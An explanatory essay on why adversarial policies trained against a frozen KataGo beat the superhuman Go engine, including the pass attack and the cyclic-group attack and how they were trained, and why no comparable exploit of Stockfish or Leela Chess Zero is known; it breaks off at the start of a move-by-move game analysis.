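# Why adversarial policies beat superhuman Go engines while no comparable exploit of chess engines is known

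## The two games, their engines and the idea of an adversarial policy

Go and chess are two-player board games, and computer programs called engines have for years played both better than any human. In 2022 and 2023, researchers found that a Go engine can be this strong and still lose regularly to a much worse player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes how they trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest public Go engine, at settings well beyond human level. Against people, though, the program plays poorly. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it, and after more than 2,300 games against players on an online server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. Nobody has reported a comparable result against a top chess engine. Perhaps something in chess, or in the way chess engines work,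 protects them, or perhaps fewer people have tried.

### The rules of Go

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and stones don't move once placed. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points directly beside a group are its liberties. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, they remove the whole group from the board, whatever its size.

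Much of the game depends on whether a group can avoid capture. Suppose a white group encloses a single empty point, which Go players call an eye, and Black surrounds the group from outside. Black can fill the outside liberties one by one and then play in the eye as the capturing move. If the group encloses two separate eyes, Black cannot capture it, because a stone played in either eye has no liberties and captures nothing while the other eye is open. A group with two eyes, or with a sure way of making them, is alive. A group that can neither make two eyes, nor connect to a living neighbour, nor capture the stones around it is dead, though its stones may stay on the board to the end because nobody needs to spend moves on removing them. Judging whether a group is alive therefore requires reading ahead. When two surrounded groups can each survive only by capturing the other, the one that runs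 out of liberties first dies. KataGo's most serious errors concern groups that form a closed ring, which its network rates as safe when they are about to be captured.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores a point for every stone it has on the board and every empty point it surrounds. Before scoring, human players agree which groups are dead and remove them. Computer matches usually follow the Tromp–Taylor rules instead, which treat every stone left on the board as alive. Wang and colleagues used a variant that removes stones only inside enemy territory that its owner could hold even by passing every turn. Under such rules, a player who passes too early can lose a game that two humans would agree that player had won, and one of the team's two attacks on KataGo relied on this.

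Black moves first, which is worth several points, so White receives compensation, called komi. Wang and colleagues set it at 6.5 points. Scores on the board are whole numbers, so the half point rules out a tie. The Tromp–Taylor rules also forbid a move that recreates an earlier position, so play cannot repeat forever, and every game has a winner.

### The rules of chess

Chess has a smaller board than Go, with 64 squares against 361 points. Each side starts with sixteen pieces that move and capture enemy pieces, so the number of pieces on the board can only fall. The aim is checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can parry, and even a large lead in pieces does not by itself win the game.

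Many chess games end in a draw. A game is drawn when the side to move has no legal move but its king is not under attack (stalemate), when the same position occurs for the third time, when each side makes fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, or when neither side has enough pieces left to checkmate. The players can also agree to a draw. A chess player in a worse position can therefore try for a draw, which counts as half a win, whereas a Go player who finishes even half a point behind loses.

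Chess players may not pass. An extra move usually helps, but in some positions, mostly in the endgame, every legal move makes matters worse and a player who could pass would be safe. This is called zugzwang, German for "compulsion to move". It doesn't normally arise in Go because players may pass, but Wang and colleagues created an artificial case by modifying KataGo so that it could hardly ever pass. In a Go standoff called seki, whoever plays first in a shared pocket loses the stones there. In one such position, the unmodified engine, playing Black, passed and won by 8.5 points. The modified engine had to play, lost its stones and lost the game by 25.5 points.

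### Engines that learn by self-play

The leading Go engines and one family of chess engines follow the design of AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in 2018. They include KataGo and Leela Zero in Go and Leela Chess Zero in chess. (The two Leelas are separate programs.) Each combines a large neural network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which selectively grows a tree of possible continuations. The network guides the search with two outputs for each position. The policy output is a set of probabilities for the next move, and the value output is an estimate of who will win. An engine's visits are the number of positions the search adds to its tree before each move, and they are the usual measure of how much computation the engine uses for a move.

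These engines learn by self-play, meaning they train on games against themselves. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), by KataGo's creator David Wu, describes one version of the procedure. The current network plays both sides of a game, using tree search to choose moves, with some random noise added to the policy so that the search also tries unexpected moves. Training then shifts the policy output towards the moves the search preferred and the value output towards the actual result of the game. Search usually improves on the network alone, so imitating the search makes the network a little stronger, and the stronger network produces better games to learn from. In KataGo's training, a new network replaced the current one for generating games only if it won at least 100 of 200 test games against it.

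Self-play can leave weaknesses in an engine, because an engine that plays only itself sees the positions that its own style leads to. A class of positions that neither side steers towards can stay unexamined for millions of games. Tricks that are easy to find, however, will turn up in self-play sooner or later, and the network will learn to avoid them. Wang and colleagues make this point, and note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training runs are far from that ideal.

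Wang and colleagues used the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven, to estimate the strength of the KataGo network they attacked. Without search, taking moves straight from its policy output, the network rated about 2,740, the level of a weak professional. It passed the best humans at around 128 visits, and at 512 visits they estimated it at about 4,500, more than 600 points above the top-ranked player of the time. The estimate rests on a chain of engine-against-engine comparisons, anchored by a series in which another program, ELF OpenGo, beat four leading professionals 20–0. It assumes that if A outranks B and B outranks C, then A beats C. The attack on KataGo is a counterexample to this, though the assumption seems safe for ordinary opponents.

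A match in July 2026 gives a more direct comparison. Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean professional ranked first in the world, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong report on the deciding game. Shin had five hours a game and KataGo 20 seconds a move. The handicap is worth a starting lead of about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese account of the second game. In that game, Shin used a long opening sequence to settle much of the board early and leave the engine less room to catch up. He defended his lead with sound play, unlike the program that beat KataGo in 2022, which played oddly. The result is also consistent with the Elo estimate, since an engine could win nearly every even game by fewer than 17 points.

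The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked was convolutional, meaning that information passes between neighbouring points layer by layer. In August 2026 the project began moving its self-play to transformers, which can relate any two points on the board directly. KataGo's training site, through which volunteers donate computing time, had collected about 106 million training games by November 2026.

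### Stockfish and the search of millions of positions

The strongest chess engine, Stockfish, uses an older method called alpha-beta search, which examines all replies to a given depth except those that cannot change the result. According to Stockfish's notes on version 18, it searches more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware. At that speed, evaluating each position has to take little compute.

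For most of Stockfish's history, its evaluation was a set of handwritten rules. In August 2020, according to the Stockfish blog, the project added a small neural network called an NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". The network is efficient to update because most of the previous calculation still holds when one piece moves. It returns a value for the position but no move probabilities, so it has no equivalent of KataGo's policy output. Stockfish 16.1 removed the handwritten rules entirely in 2024.

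According to Stockfish's notes on version 19, this small network was trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Stockfish's evaluation is therefore in good part a compressed copy of Leela Chess Zero's, and the two engines differ mainly in search and network size. Any misjudgement that ran throughout Leela's evaluations would probably leave traces in Stockfish's, although Stockfish searches so many positions that it might correct the error in time.

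No human can compete with Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero. Stockfish's developers describe it as stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware. In 2020 they estimated that Stockfish 11, running on an ordinary four-core processor, could play level with the human champion while using a thousandth of the champion's time, and later versions are stronger still. Leela Chess Zero is not far behind. The two met in January 2026 in the final of a cup at the Top Chess Engine Championship, a long-running tournament for engines. Stockfish won seven games, drew twelve and lost three, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

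As of late 2026 the engines compare as follows.

| Engine | Game | Search | Evaluation | Source of training data | Strength relative to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 1.18 | Go | MCTS | Large transformer with policy and value outputs | Self-play | An earlier version lost 1–2 in July 2026 to the top-ranked human, who had a two-stone start |
| Leela Zero | Go | MCTS | Large network with policy and value outputs | Self-play | Above any human, given enough visits |
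| Leela Chess Zero 0.33 | Chess | MCTS | Large network with policy and value outputs | Self-play | Far above any human; somewhat below Stockfish |
| Stockfish 19 | Chess | Alpha-beta | Small, fast network with a value output only | Positions scored by a Leela Chess Zero network | Far above any human, even on weak hardware |

### Adversarial policies

In machine learning, a policy is any rule for choosing actions, so here the word means a whole player, not a network's policy output. An adversarial policy is a player trained only to beat one particular opponent, the victim, using legal moves. The victim is frozen, meaning it does not learn during the attack, just as an engine on someone's computer plays the same way until the owner updates it.

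Freezing the victim makes the attacker's problem much easier to state. Write *s* for the current situation, *a* for the adversary's action and *v* for the victim's. In the full game the next situation depends on both actions, through some function *T*(*s*, *a*, *v*). Once the victim is fixed, *v* is just a draw from a known kind of source, the victim's own policy at *s*, and the attacker can fold it into the rules of the world:

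*T*′(*s*, *a*) = *T*(*s*, *a*, *v*), where *v* is drawn from the victim's policy at *s*.

The two-player contest is now a single-player task, so the attacker can use ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding the adversary for each win. The adversary only has to find a way to win that this opponent's particular habits leave open, and it need not play well in general. Its win rate gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent could gain against the victim than against a perfect player.

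Wang and colleagues gave the attacker what they call gray-box access. It could run the victim's network on any position and read the outputs, but it could not see the weights, the numbers inside the network that are set by training. This access lets the adversary predict the victim's likely replies while planning its own moves, and anyone who can run a copy of an engine already has it. Without the weights, the adversary could not begin as a copy of KataGo and had to start from a random network.

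The attacker can change the board only by playing moves. Wang and colleagues contrast their method with that of Lan and colleagues, who in 2022 made KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits by adding two specially chosen moves to a position. Wang and colleagues object that an opponent able to impose moves on the engine would have simpler ways to win, such as making it resign.

The idea of an adversarial policy began with simulated robots. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, took virtual wrestlers, footballers and runners that other researchers had trained by self-play, and trained a new opponent against each. Their attacker had access only to the victim's actions, whereas Wang and colleagues later gave theirs access to the victim's network. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line while a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker, which had trained alongside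 the runner, won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner failed to reach the line even though nobody was really in its way. Training the adversary took less than 3% of the victim's training time.

Two checks helped explain this. Gleave and colleagues blindfolded the runner by replacing its view of the opponent with a fixed, typical starting posture. The runner then did worse against the ordinary blocker but beat the adversary 99% of the time. So the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw, and hardly needed to obstruct it physically. They also tried two opponents that were merely strange, one that moved at random and one that was completely limp. These won less than 1% of the time in the running game and in sumo, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough and the adversary had found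 a specific weakness.

Further training against the adversary removed that weakness in the victim. When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained victim, they found a new adversary that did rely on getting physically in the way. They also found victims easier to attack when the opponent had a complicated, human-like body than when it had a simpler four-legged one. That comparison covers only two body types and is weak evidence about board games, but it is an early hint that the size of the space in which an adversary can manoeuvre may matter.

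The robots were not especially good at their sports, and small disturbances to their movements could make them fall. A Go engine chooses from a limited set of moves instead of controlling a body, plays far better than any human, and can search ahead before it moves. These features made KataGo a harder target, and top chess engines share them. Wang and colleagues said that Go engines might be unusually vulnerable, and proposed trying the same attack on strong systems in other games.

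## What would count as a comparable exploit

One way to compare Go and chess engines would be to calculate their exploitability exactly, since an adversary's win rate gives only a lower bound. Game theorists call the strategy that scores highest against one given opponent a best response. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Let *π*₁ be the engine's play when it moves first and *π*₂ its play when it moves second. Let *b*(*π*) be the best response to either, and let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the average results of the first and second player. Then

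exploitability = ½ [*u*₁(*b*(*π*₂), *π*₂) + *u*₂(*π*₁, *b*(*π*₁))].

Exploitability is the average result an ideal opponent, called the engine's best response, gets by playing the engine with both colours. If the first player can secure a result *v* with perfect play, the second can secure only −*v*, so the comparison with perfect play cancels out of the formula. A perfect engine therefore has an exploitability of 0, and an engine that loses every game to its best response has the maximum of 1.

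### Why the exact figure says little

A deterministic engine always answers the same moves in the same way, so a line that beats it once will beat it every time. Go with a half-point komi has no draws, so one colour wins with perfect play. When the engine has the losing colour, the best response to it wins. When the engine has the winning colour, the best response still wins if there is at least one line on which the engine loses its winning position. A deterministic Go engine therefore has an exploitability of exactly 1, unless no opponent can ever make it lose a won game. In chess, where most experts expect perfect play to end in a draw, the possible values are 0, ½ and 1.

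Nobody can play Go perfectly, so a deterministic engine far above the human champion would almost certainly score 1. A program that picks its moves at random would score almost exactly the same.

Real engines usually vary their moves a little, which allows exploitability values in between, but nobody can compute them exactly. Researchers have calculated exact exploitability for a two-player form of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, while Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. Attackers must therefore rely on the lower bound, which depends on how well they train the opponent. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues trained such opponents against two Go engines of the AlphaZero type. Their opponent won about 20% of games against one engine and 40% against the other, even though the second was about 200 Elo points stronger. They then retrained the opponent in stages, starting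 against an engine with almost no search and gradually adding more, and its win rate against the unchanged engines rose to around 90%.

The same researchers compared two players of Leduc poker, a simplified game in which exploitability can be calculated exactly. One always folded, and the other used a strategy from seven rounds of CFR+, an algorithm that gets closer to perfect play the longer it runs. Their exploitabilities were almost equal, at 1 and 1.01, but a learning opponent found the second player much harder to exploit. Strong board-game engines differ from weak ones in the same way, in that it is harder to find a winning line against them.

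*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines an engine's training-compute robustness at a given win rate as the least computation needed to train an opponent that reaches that win rate while using no more computation per move than the engine. At a 50% win rate, this is at most the computation used to train the engine itself, because a copy of the engine would win half its games. An attack is therefore informative only if it takes much less computation to train than the engine did.

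### Four tests

A chess result would be comparable to the Go result if the exploiter used only legal moves, won repeatedly against a fixed victim at superhuman settings, needed far less compute to train than the victim did, and was otherwise weak at chess. These conditions largely follow those Wang and colleagues set for their attack on KataGo.

A move is legal if the rules for which the developers trained and configured the victim engine allow it. The attacker may study a copy of the engine beforehand.

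The search settings needed for superhuman play vary by network. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold at 64 visits for a KataGo network from the end of 2023, half the figure for the 2022 network. Stockfish is superhuman on almost any hardware. How many wins count as repeated depends on the exploiter's ordinary strength. On the Elo scale, a player rated *D* points below its opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) per game. A player rated 800 points lower should therefore score about one point in 100 games, so even 20 wins in 100 would show that something other than general strength was responsible. In chess, a weak player who drew with Stockfish most of the time would also be far above expectation, though that would be a lesser result than winning.

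The computation test divides the computation used to train the adversary by the computation used to train the victim. Wang and colleagues estimate that their main adversary took about 14% of the computation spent on KataGo. The ratio is misleading when the victim had little training. Tseng and colleagues briefly trained a transformer network to play Go, and their successful adversary against it used more than four times as much computation as the victim. For Stockfish, it is hard to decide what to count as the victim's computation. Its training relied on scores from a Leela network, and much of its strength lies in search code that programmers have refined for years. A fair comparison would have to count at least the computation used to train Leela.

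The last test, non-transitivity, separates an exploit from ordinary superiority. The Elo scale assumes that players form a single order of strength, and non-transitivity is the failure of that assumption, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues looked for and found a cycle in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats amateur humans, and those amateurs beat the adversary. The cycle spans almost the whole range of skill, which was surprising because Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that games such as Go become more transitive as players get better.

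A chess exploiter wouldn't need to be as weak as that. An engine rated several hundred points below Stockfish that regularly beat it would count, even if it could beat every human. Few people could judge how strange such an engine's play was, so a related standard from Tseng and colleagues would help. They call an engine human-robust if there is no point in a game at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over for some moves without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better. KataGo fails this standard against trained adversaries, because an amateur who took over at the right moment would avoid its losing mistakes.

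### The pass attack

Wang and colleagues' first attack on KataGo is a difficult case because it easily meets some of the tests but is much less impressive than their second. The adversary fenced off one corner of the board and scattered loose stones across the rest, where KataGo's stones dominated. KataGo passed as if the game were over, and the adversary passed too, ending the game. Under Tromp–Taylor scoring, most of KataGo's territory did not count because of the loose stones, and the adversary won on the points in its corner.

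This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's network without search, but it lost to human amateurs. Training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. In a separate set of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. KataGo's value output after its last move gave it a better than 99.5% chance of winning in every game. On average, the network predicted a lead of about 134 points one move before it lost by 86. The adversary's value output was almost exactly right, so a neural network can learn to judge these positions. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's network misjudged them because they hardly resembled the positions in its self-play games.

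Many Go players thought the result was an artifact of the scoring, since KataGo would have won under human conventions. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made this objection in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, as did several commenters in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an online discussion of the first version of the attack. Some commenters thought KataGo had trained under more lenient rules, so the two players were in effect playing different games. But the rules KataGo trained under remove loose stones only from fully secure territory, and its territory in these games was not secure enough. One commenter withdrew the objection after working through the definition.

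One of the researchers replied in the same discussion that KataGo had trained under several rule sets, including the one used in the attack, and that with a little search it found that passing would lose. Wang and colleagues add that they had switched off the options that make KataGo pass early to suit human opponents. They seem to be right about the rules, because KataGo had the rules as an input and the adversary beat it using only legal moves.

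The stronger objection is that the pass attack beat only KataGo's network playing without search. One commenter argued that a network's quick judgement is not meant to solve every problem, because search exists to catch its mistakes. The adversary's results against KataGo with search support this. It won 15% of games at 8 visits. When it modelled KataGo's search exactly, which takes much more computation, it won 88% at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. It could not exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more. Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional, so the pass attack does not count as an exploit of an engine at superhuman settings.

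Crude programs could also win this way. Wang and colleagues tried one that placed stones at random around the edge of the board. When KataGo played without search, the program won every game against a network from about a quarter of the way through training, and 45% of its games as White against the strongest network. It was much less successful when either network used four or more visits.

The patch was also simple. The researchers changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when its remaining legal moves all lay inside its own secure territory. The adversary then lost every game, and the patched engine was about as strong as before, winning 461 of 1,000 games against the original at 2,048 visits. However, the patched engine played on in games that were already decided and could lose its stones in a seki. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against it, and that adversary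 learned the attack on ring-shaped groups, which works even against deep search.

A chess counterpart to the pass attack would be a program that beat Leela Chess Zero playing from its policy output without search. Such a program would be worth knowing about, but players do not use Leela without search, and beating it that way would not match the later Go result.

### Stronger engines, memorised games and prepared openings

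A new engine can pass every test except the last. KataGo beat both Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo after the equivalent of 513 days of computation on one graphics processor. Its moves were legal, its opponents were superhuman, and its training was far more efficient than theirs. But KataGo won by playing better Go, and it would also have beaten the humans and engines that its opponents beat. Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call such a result an attack. A new version of Stockfish that beats the previous version is a similar case.

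Win rates alone may not show whether an engine has a blind spot, a class of positions that it misjudges systematically. Tseng and colleagues hardened a KataGo network through nine rounds of training against adversaries, then tested it at 4,096 visits. The ordinary network they had started from beat it in 66% of games, and their last adversary beat it in 59%, but only the adversary's wins were evidence of a blind spot. The adversary was trained with about a quarter of the computation used for the hardened network, and it won by attacking a ring-shaped group.

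Memorised games pose the opposite problem, because they pass all four tests if the tests are read literally. Stockfish lost three games to Leela Chess Zero in the cup final of January 2026. If Stockfish always repeated its moves, a beginner could copy Leela's side of one of those games and win as often as they liked. The moves would be legal, copying them would take almost no effort, and the beginner would still be weak against everyone else. In practice, Stockfish's search varies from run to run when it uses several processor threads, so it would soon play a different move and the beginner would have no memorised reply. A developer could get the same effect by making the engine choose at random between moves of nearly equal value.

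Repeated wins should therefore count only if they come in different games. A comparable exploit must still work when the victim changes its moves, which is possible only if it relies on a blind spot. The Go attack meets this condition. Wang and colleagues point out that the adversary had found a strategy a person could learn rather than a special sequence of moves.

Opening preparation by computer falls between a memorised game and a blind spot. A chess player who knows which opening the opponent will choose can use an engine to look for a strong new move in it. Against another engine, this could yield a won position, and it might work several times before the engine's developers noticed. If only another top engine could win from that position, this is just one strong player beating another with a head start. A good prepared move is also good against other opponents, at least in the same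 position, whereas the Go adversary's moves are bad against almost everyone except its victim. A prepared line would come closer to a comparable exploit if it led reliably, through many different move orders, to a kind of position that a much weaker player could win against Stockfish.

### Misjudged positions and moves the opponent never made

An engine can misjudge a position without getting a worse result. For example, it may show a large advantage in a drawn position but still play moves that hold the draw. Such errors are useful clues for an attacker, but they become exploits only if an opponent can steer the game towards them and gain from them.

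Work by Lan and colleagues shows that making an engine misjudge a position can be very different from beating it in a game. They added one or two stones to positions from 99 games, including games by AlphaGo programs and leading professionals. Each added stone had to be "meaningless": a stronger examiner, KataGo with 800 visits, had to rate it as worth about as much as passing. In one version of the attack, they looked for stones that changed the target network's estimate of who was winning by at least half of the full scale, although the true balance had hardly changed. In the other, they looked for stones that made the network choose a move that worsened its position by at least as much.

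Without search, adding up to two stones let the researchers distort KataGo's evaluation in every game and make it choose a losing move in 92% of them. With 50 visits a move, the attack still worked on more than half of a smaller set of games. In one example, two added stones led KataGo to save four of its own stones when it should have captured a large white group. Three amateur players briefly checked a sample of 100 cases and agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90%. They could recognise all the wrong moves made by networks without search, but only 70% of those made with search. The researchers traced many of the errors to the networks' heavy reliance on the most recent moves, which are part of their input.

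But nobody won a game this way. The two-stone attack adds a stone of the victim's own colour, so the attacker has in effect moved for both sides. Wang and colleagues note that the altered history also presents a poor move as the engine's latest choice, though the engine did not choose it. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could find such positions but not systematically lead an engine into them. The attack therefore fails the tests of legal play and repeated wins. A similar result in chess would show that a network's judgement is fragile, which may well be true, but it would not show whether an opponent could exploit this.

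Tampering with the game file would not count as a comparable exploit, because it targets the software around the engine and would work equally well against a perfect player. A program that can edit the file that stores the position could remove Stockfish's queen, and Stockfish might then resign. The program would have beaten a superhuman engine with almost no effort, and it may know almost no chess.

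### Is the Go result only preparation?

Some people doubt that the Go result deserves its special status. The adversary played about a million training games against frozen copies of KataGo, with access to its network's outputs. These skeptics argue that anyone who could play a million games against a perfect copy of a human chess champion would surely find ways to beat the champion too. On this view, the researchers prepared for an opponent as any chess player does before an important game, only on a larger scale, and KataGo's one real handicap was that it could not adapt.

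KataGo was at a serious disadvantage because its network stayed frozen while the adversary trained against it, and the adversary's wins do not mean that it understands Go better than KataGo. But preparation against a human champion would normally produce strong moves, and the person using them would have to play well once the prepared moves ran out. The adversary plays badly throughout, and its method is simple enough that one of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the game records and beat KataGo without a computer's help. It would be surprising if a human champion had a flaw that a beginner's moves could exploit again and again. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it in this way before.

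The comparison with chess doesn't depend much on whether the word "preparation" fits, because attackers can get similar access to chess engines. Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero are free to download, so an attacker can play a frozen copy of either as many times as their computers allow, and can read Leela's policy and value outputs just as Wang and colleagues read KataGo's.

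## How the attack on Go engines was trained and what it won

To train their adversary, Wang and colleagues kept most of KataGo's training code and changed the parts that would otherwise have produced another strong Go player.

### Victim-play

In self-play, an engine plays against itself and trains on data from both sides. Wang and colleagues instead had the adversary play a frozen KataGo, and they trained the adversary's network only on positions where the adversary was to move. They call this victim-play. Training on KataGo's moves as well would have taught the adversary to imitate KataGo. Because KataGo was frozen, a trick that worked against it kept working, and training could reinforce it over thousands of games.

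The adversary's network was almost certainly too small to outplay KataGo at ordinary Go. It had 6 blocks of layers and kept 96 numbers for each point of the board, while KataGo's strongest network at the time had 40 blocks and 256 numbers and needed about 48 times as much arithmetic per evaluation. The adversary searched 600 visits a move, similar to what KataGo used in its own training games.

### Adversarial tree search

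KataGo's search adds one position to its tree at a time. It walks down from the current position, choosing a move at each step, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It adds that position and evaluates it with the network. Wherever the engine itself is to move, at a position *x*, the walk goes to the next position *c* that has the highest score on this formula:

*V*(*c*) + *α* · *P*(*c*) · √(*N*(*x*) − 1) / (1 + *N*(*c*)).

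*V*(*c*) is the average value output for *c* and all positions below it in the tree. *P*(*c*) is the probability that the policy output gives to the move leading to *c*, *N* is the number of positions in the tree from a given point down, and *α* is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves that have a high policy probability but that the search has hardly tried. When the opponent is to move, the search applies the same formula from the opponent's side with the same network, so it assumes a reply that the engine itself would rate as good. When the search ends, the engine usually plays the move with the most positions below it.

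That assumption is sensible in self-play, but it would make an adversary miss its best traps. Suppose a large KataGo group is one move from capture, and KataGo's policy output assigns a probability of 1% to the move that would save it. A search that assumed KataGo would recognize the danger would predict the saving move and assign no value to the threat.

Adversarial Monte Carlo tree search, or A-MCTS, therefore takes the victim's replies from the victim's own network. The sampling variant, A-MCTS-S, draws each reply at random from the victim's policy output. In the example, 99 out of 100 such draws leave the group undefended, so the adversary's search finds that the threat is worth making. When the adversary is to move, the formula above still applies, except that positions where the victim is to move no longer count towards *V* and *N* unless the game is over there. This is presumably because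 the adversary's network was not trained on positions where it is the victim's turn.

The sampling variant models KataGo exactly when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates it when it searches, because search makes it stronger. The recursive variant, A-MCTS-R, removes this error by running a complete KataGo search every time the victim is to move inside the adversary's tree. This multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. Against a KataGo with 4,096 visits, an adversary with 600 visits would need about 2.5 million evaluations for each move, so Wang and colleagues trained with the sampling variant and used the recursive one only in tests.

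They also tried an intermediate version, A-MCTS-S++. KataGo averages its policy output over rotated and reflected copies of the board before it moves. A-MCTS-S++ does the same, which takes up to eight times the computation, but it won no more games than plain sampling. Another idea was to train a copy of the victim's network to predict the victim's moves in these games, but that would have required access to the network's weights, which the researchers had ruled out.

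The adversary loses some games because it uses a low-compute model of KataGo. It lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits. The team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, found that in five of these losses the adversary had reached a won position and then made a mistake that let KataGo's group escape. The researchers returned to those five positions and let the adversary simulate KataGo with some search. It found the right move in two positions with ten simulated visits, in three with 100, and in all five with 100,000. Even a rough imitation of KataGo's search therefore helps the adversary, and it takes a small fraction of the compute KataGo uses.

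### The starting network and the curriculum

Wang and colleagues had to start from a random network, but they saw this as an advantage because such a network may explore strange strategies that a competent one would never try. In a separate run, they started an adversary from an early KataGo network and trained it against the patched KataGo that could hardly ever pass. This adversary learned to create sekis in which the patched engine had to give up its own stones, but it lost to the unpatched engine. One run is not enough to establish that the starting network was the reason, but it does show that the method can settle on a much less interesting weakness.

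A random network loses almost every game to KataGo. It can learn a little from these losses because KataGo's training method also has the network predict things other than the winner, but the researchers mainly solved the problem with a curriculum, a series of opponents of rising strength. KataGo's developers publish the networks from its whole training history, so the researchers started with an early, weak one and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary won often enough. Once the adversary could beat the strongest network playing without search, they began to increase the victim's visits. Every victim in this series had the patch that restricts passing.

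| Stage | Victim's network | Victim's search | Win rate needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Early networks with 6 blocks, the size of the adversary's | None | 50% |
| 4–6 | Networks with 10, 15 and 20 blocks | None | 50% |
| 7–11 | Networks with 40 blocks, ending with the strongest | None | 50% |
| 12–28 | The strongest network | From 2 visits up to 131,072 | 75% |

The adversary took time to find its final strategy. An expert on the team reviewed games sampled throughout training and saw no consistent plan in the early wins, though early KataGo networks often misjudged how many liberties a group had. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was regularly beating the strongest KataGo network playing without search. It lured KataGo into building one large group with few liberties and left many single stones around it that KataGo could have captured at any time. KataGo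 would then fill one of the group's last two liberties to secure a connection, and lose the whole group.

That trick won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million training steps on, the adversary mostly attacked cyclic groups, which are closed rings of connected stones that KataGo misjudges. It still struggled against search until nearly 500 million of its 545 million steps. If the researchers had stopped at 220 million steps, they would have concluded that KataGo was vulnerable only when it played without search.

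Adam Gleave, who managed the project, recalled that after the team had patched the pass attack, they doubted the method could beat the stronger KataGo. They considered cancelling the run but let it continue because they had idle processors, and a few days later the win rate jumped. His account appears in the discussion below *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* (2023), the team's summary of the work.

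While the adversary improved against strong networks, it got worse against the first victim in the curriculum. The expert's explanation is that this weak network often played unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group under attack.

### Cost and results

Wang and colleagues estimate that training the main adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day of work by one Nvidia V100 graphics processor. For KataGo they could estimate only a minimum. The KataGo project had documented 6,730 GPU-days for an earlier stage of training, and the network they attacked had learned from about 2.4 times as much data, which gives at least 15,881 GPU-days. The later data probably took more compute to produce, because it came from larger networks and deeper searches. Training the adversary therefore took about 14% as much compute as training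 KataGo, and probably a little less, unless KataGo saved an unusual amount of work by reusing old evaluations.

The adversary needed about a million games, less than 2% of the 57 million that KataGo had played. Its training computation was a larger share of KataGo's because the victim searched up to 131,072 positions for every move near the end of the curriculum. Most of the adversary's success came before that stage. After 750 GPU-days, or 4.7% of KataGo's training computation, it won 65% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits, and after 1,206 GPU-days it won 94%.

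The finished adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the patched KataGo playing without search. Against the same engine with 4,096 visits, it won 1,007 of 1,052 games, or 95.7%. The researchers then removed the patch, in case the adversary was exploiting it, and the win rate rose slightly, to 97.3% over 1,000 games. An ordinary opponent would need an Elo rating about 620 points above KataGo's to win that often. The adversary won less often when KataGo searched more deeply, but it still won most games even when KataGo used ten million visits a move.

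Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own. More search brought no improvement and may have made it worse. Ordinary engines get stronger with more search, so this is further evidence that the adversary was following a learned routine and not out-calculating KataGo.

*Cyclic attack*, a collection of game records from FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked, has ten sample games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them by between 47.5 and 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. The adversary gives KataGo most of the board to set up a single capture, so it has almost nothing left when the capture fails.

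The expert also studied ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo with 1,600 visits. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it played elsewhere and KataGo rescued the group. Some of these errors came from the sampling model, which predicted that KataGo would not defend, so capturing did not seem urgent. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement or connected the ring to another group. KataGo may have detected the danger, but the moves are also consistent with an engine routinely tidying up when it is far ahead.

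### One game in detail

Pelrine, a 6-dan amateur, analysed a typical game move by move for FAR AI's *Game analysis*. The adversary played White with 600 visits a move, and the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600.

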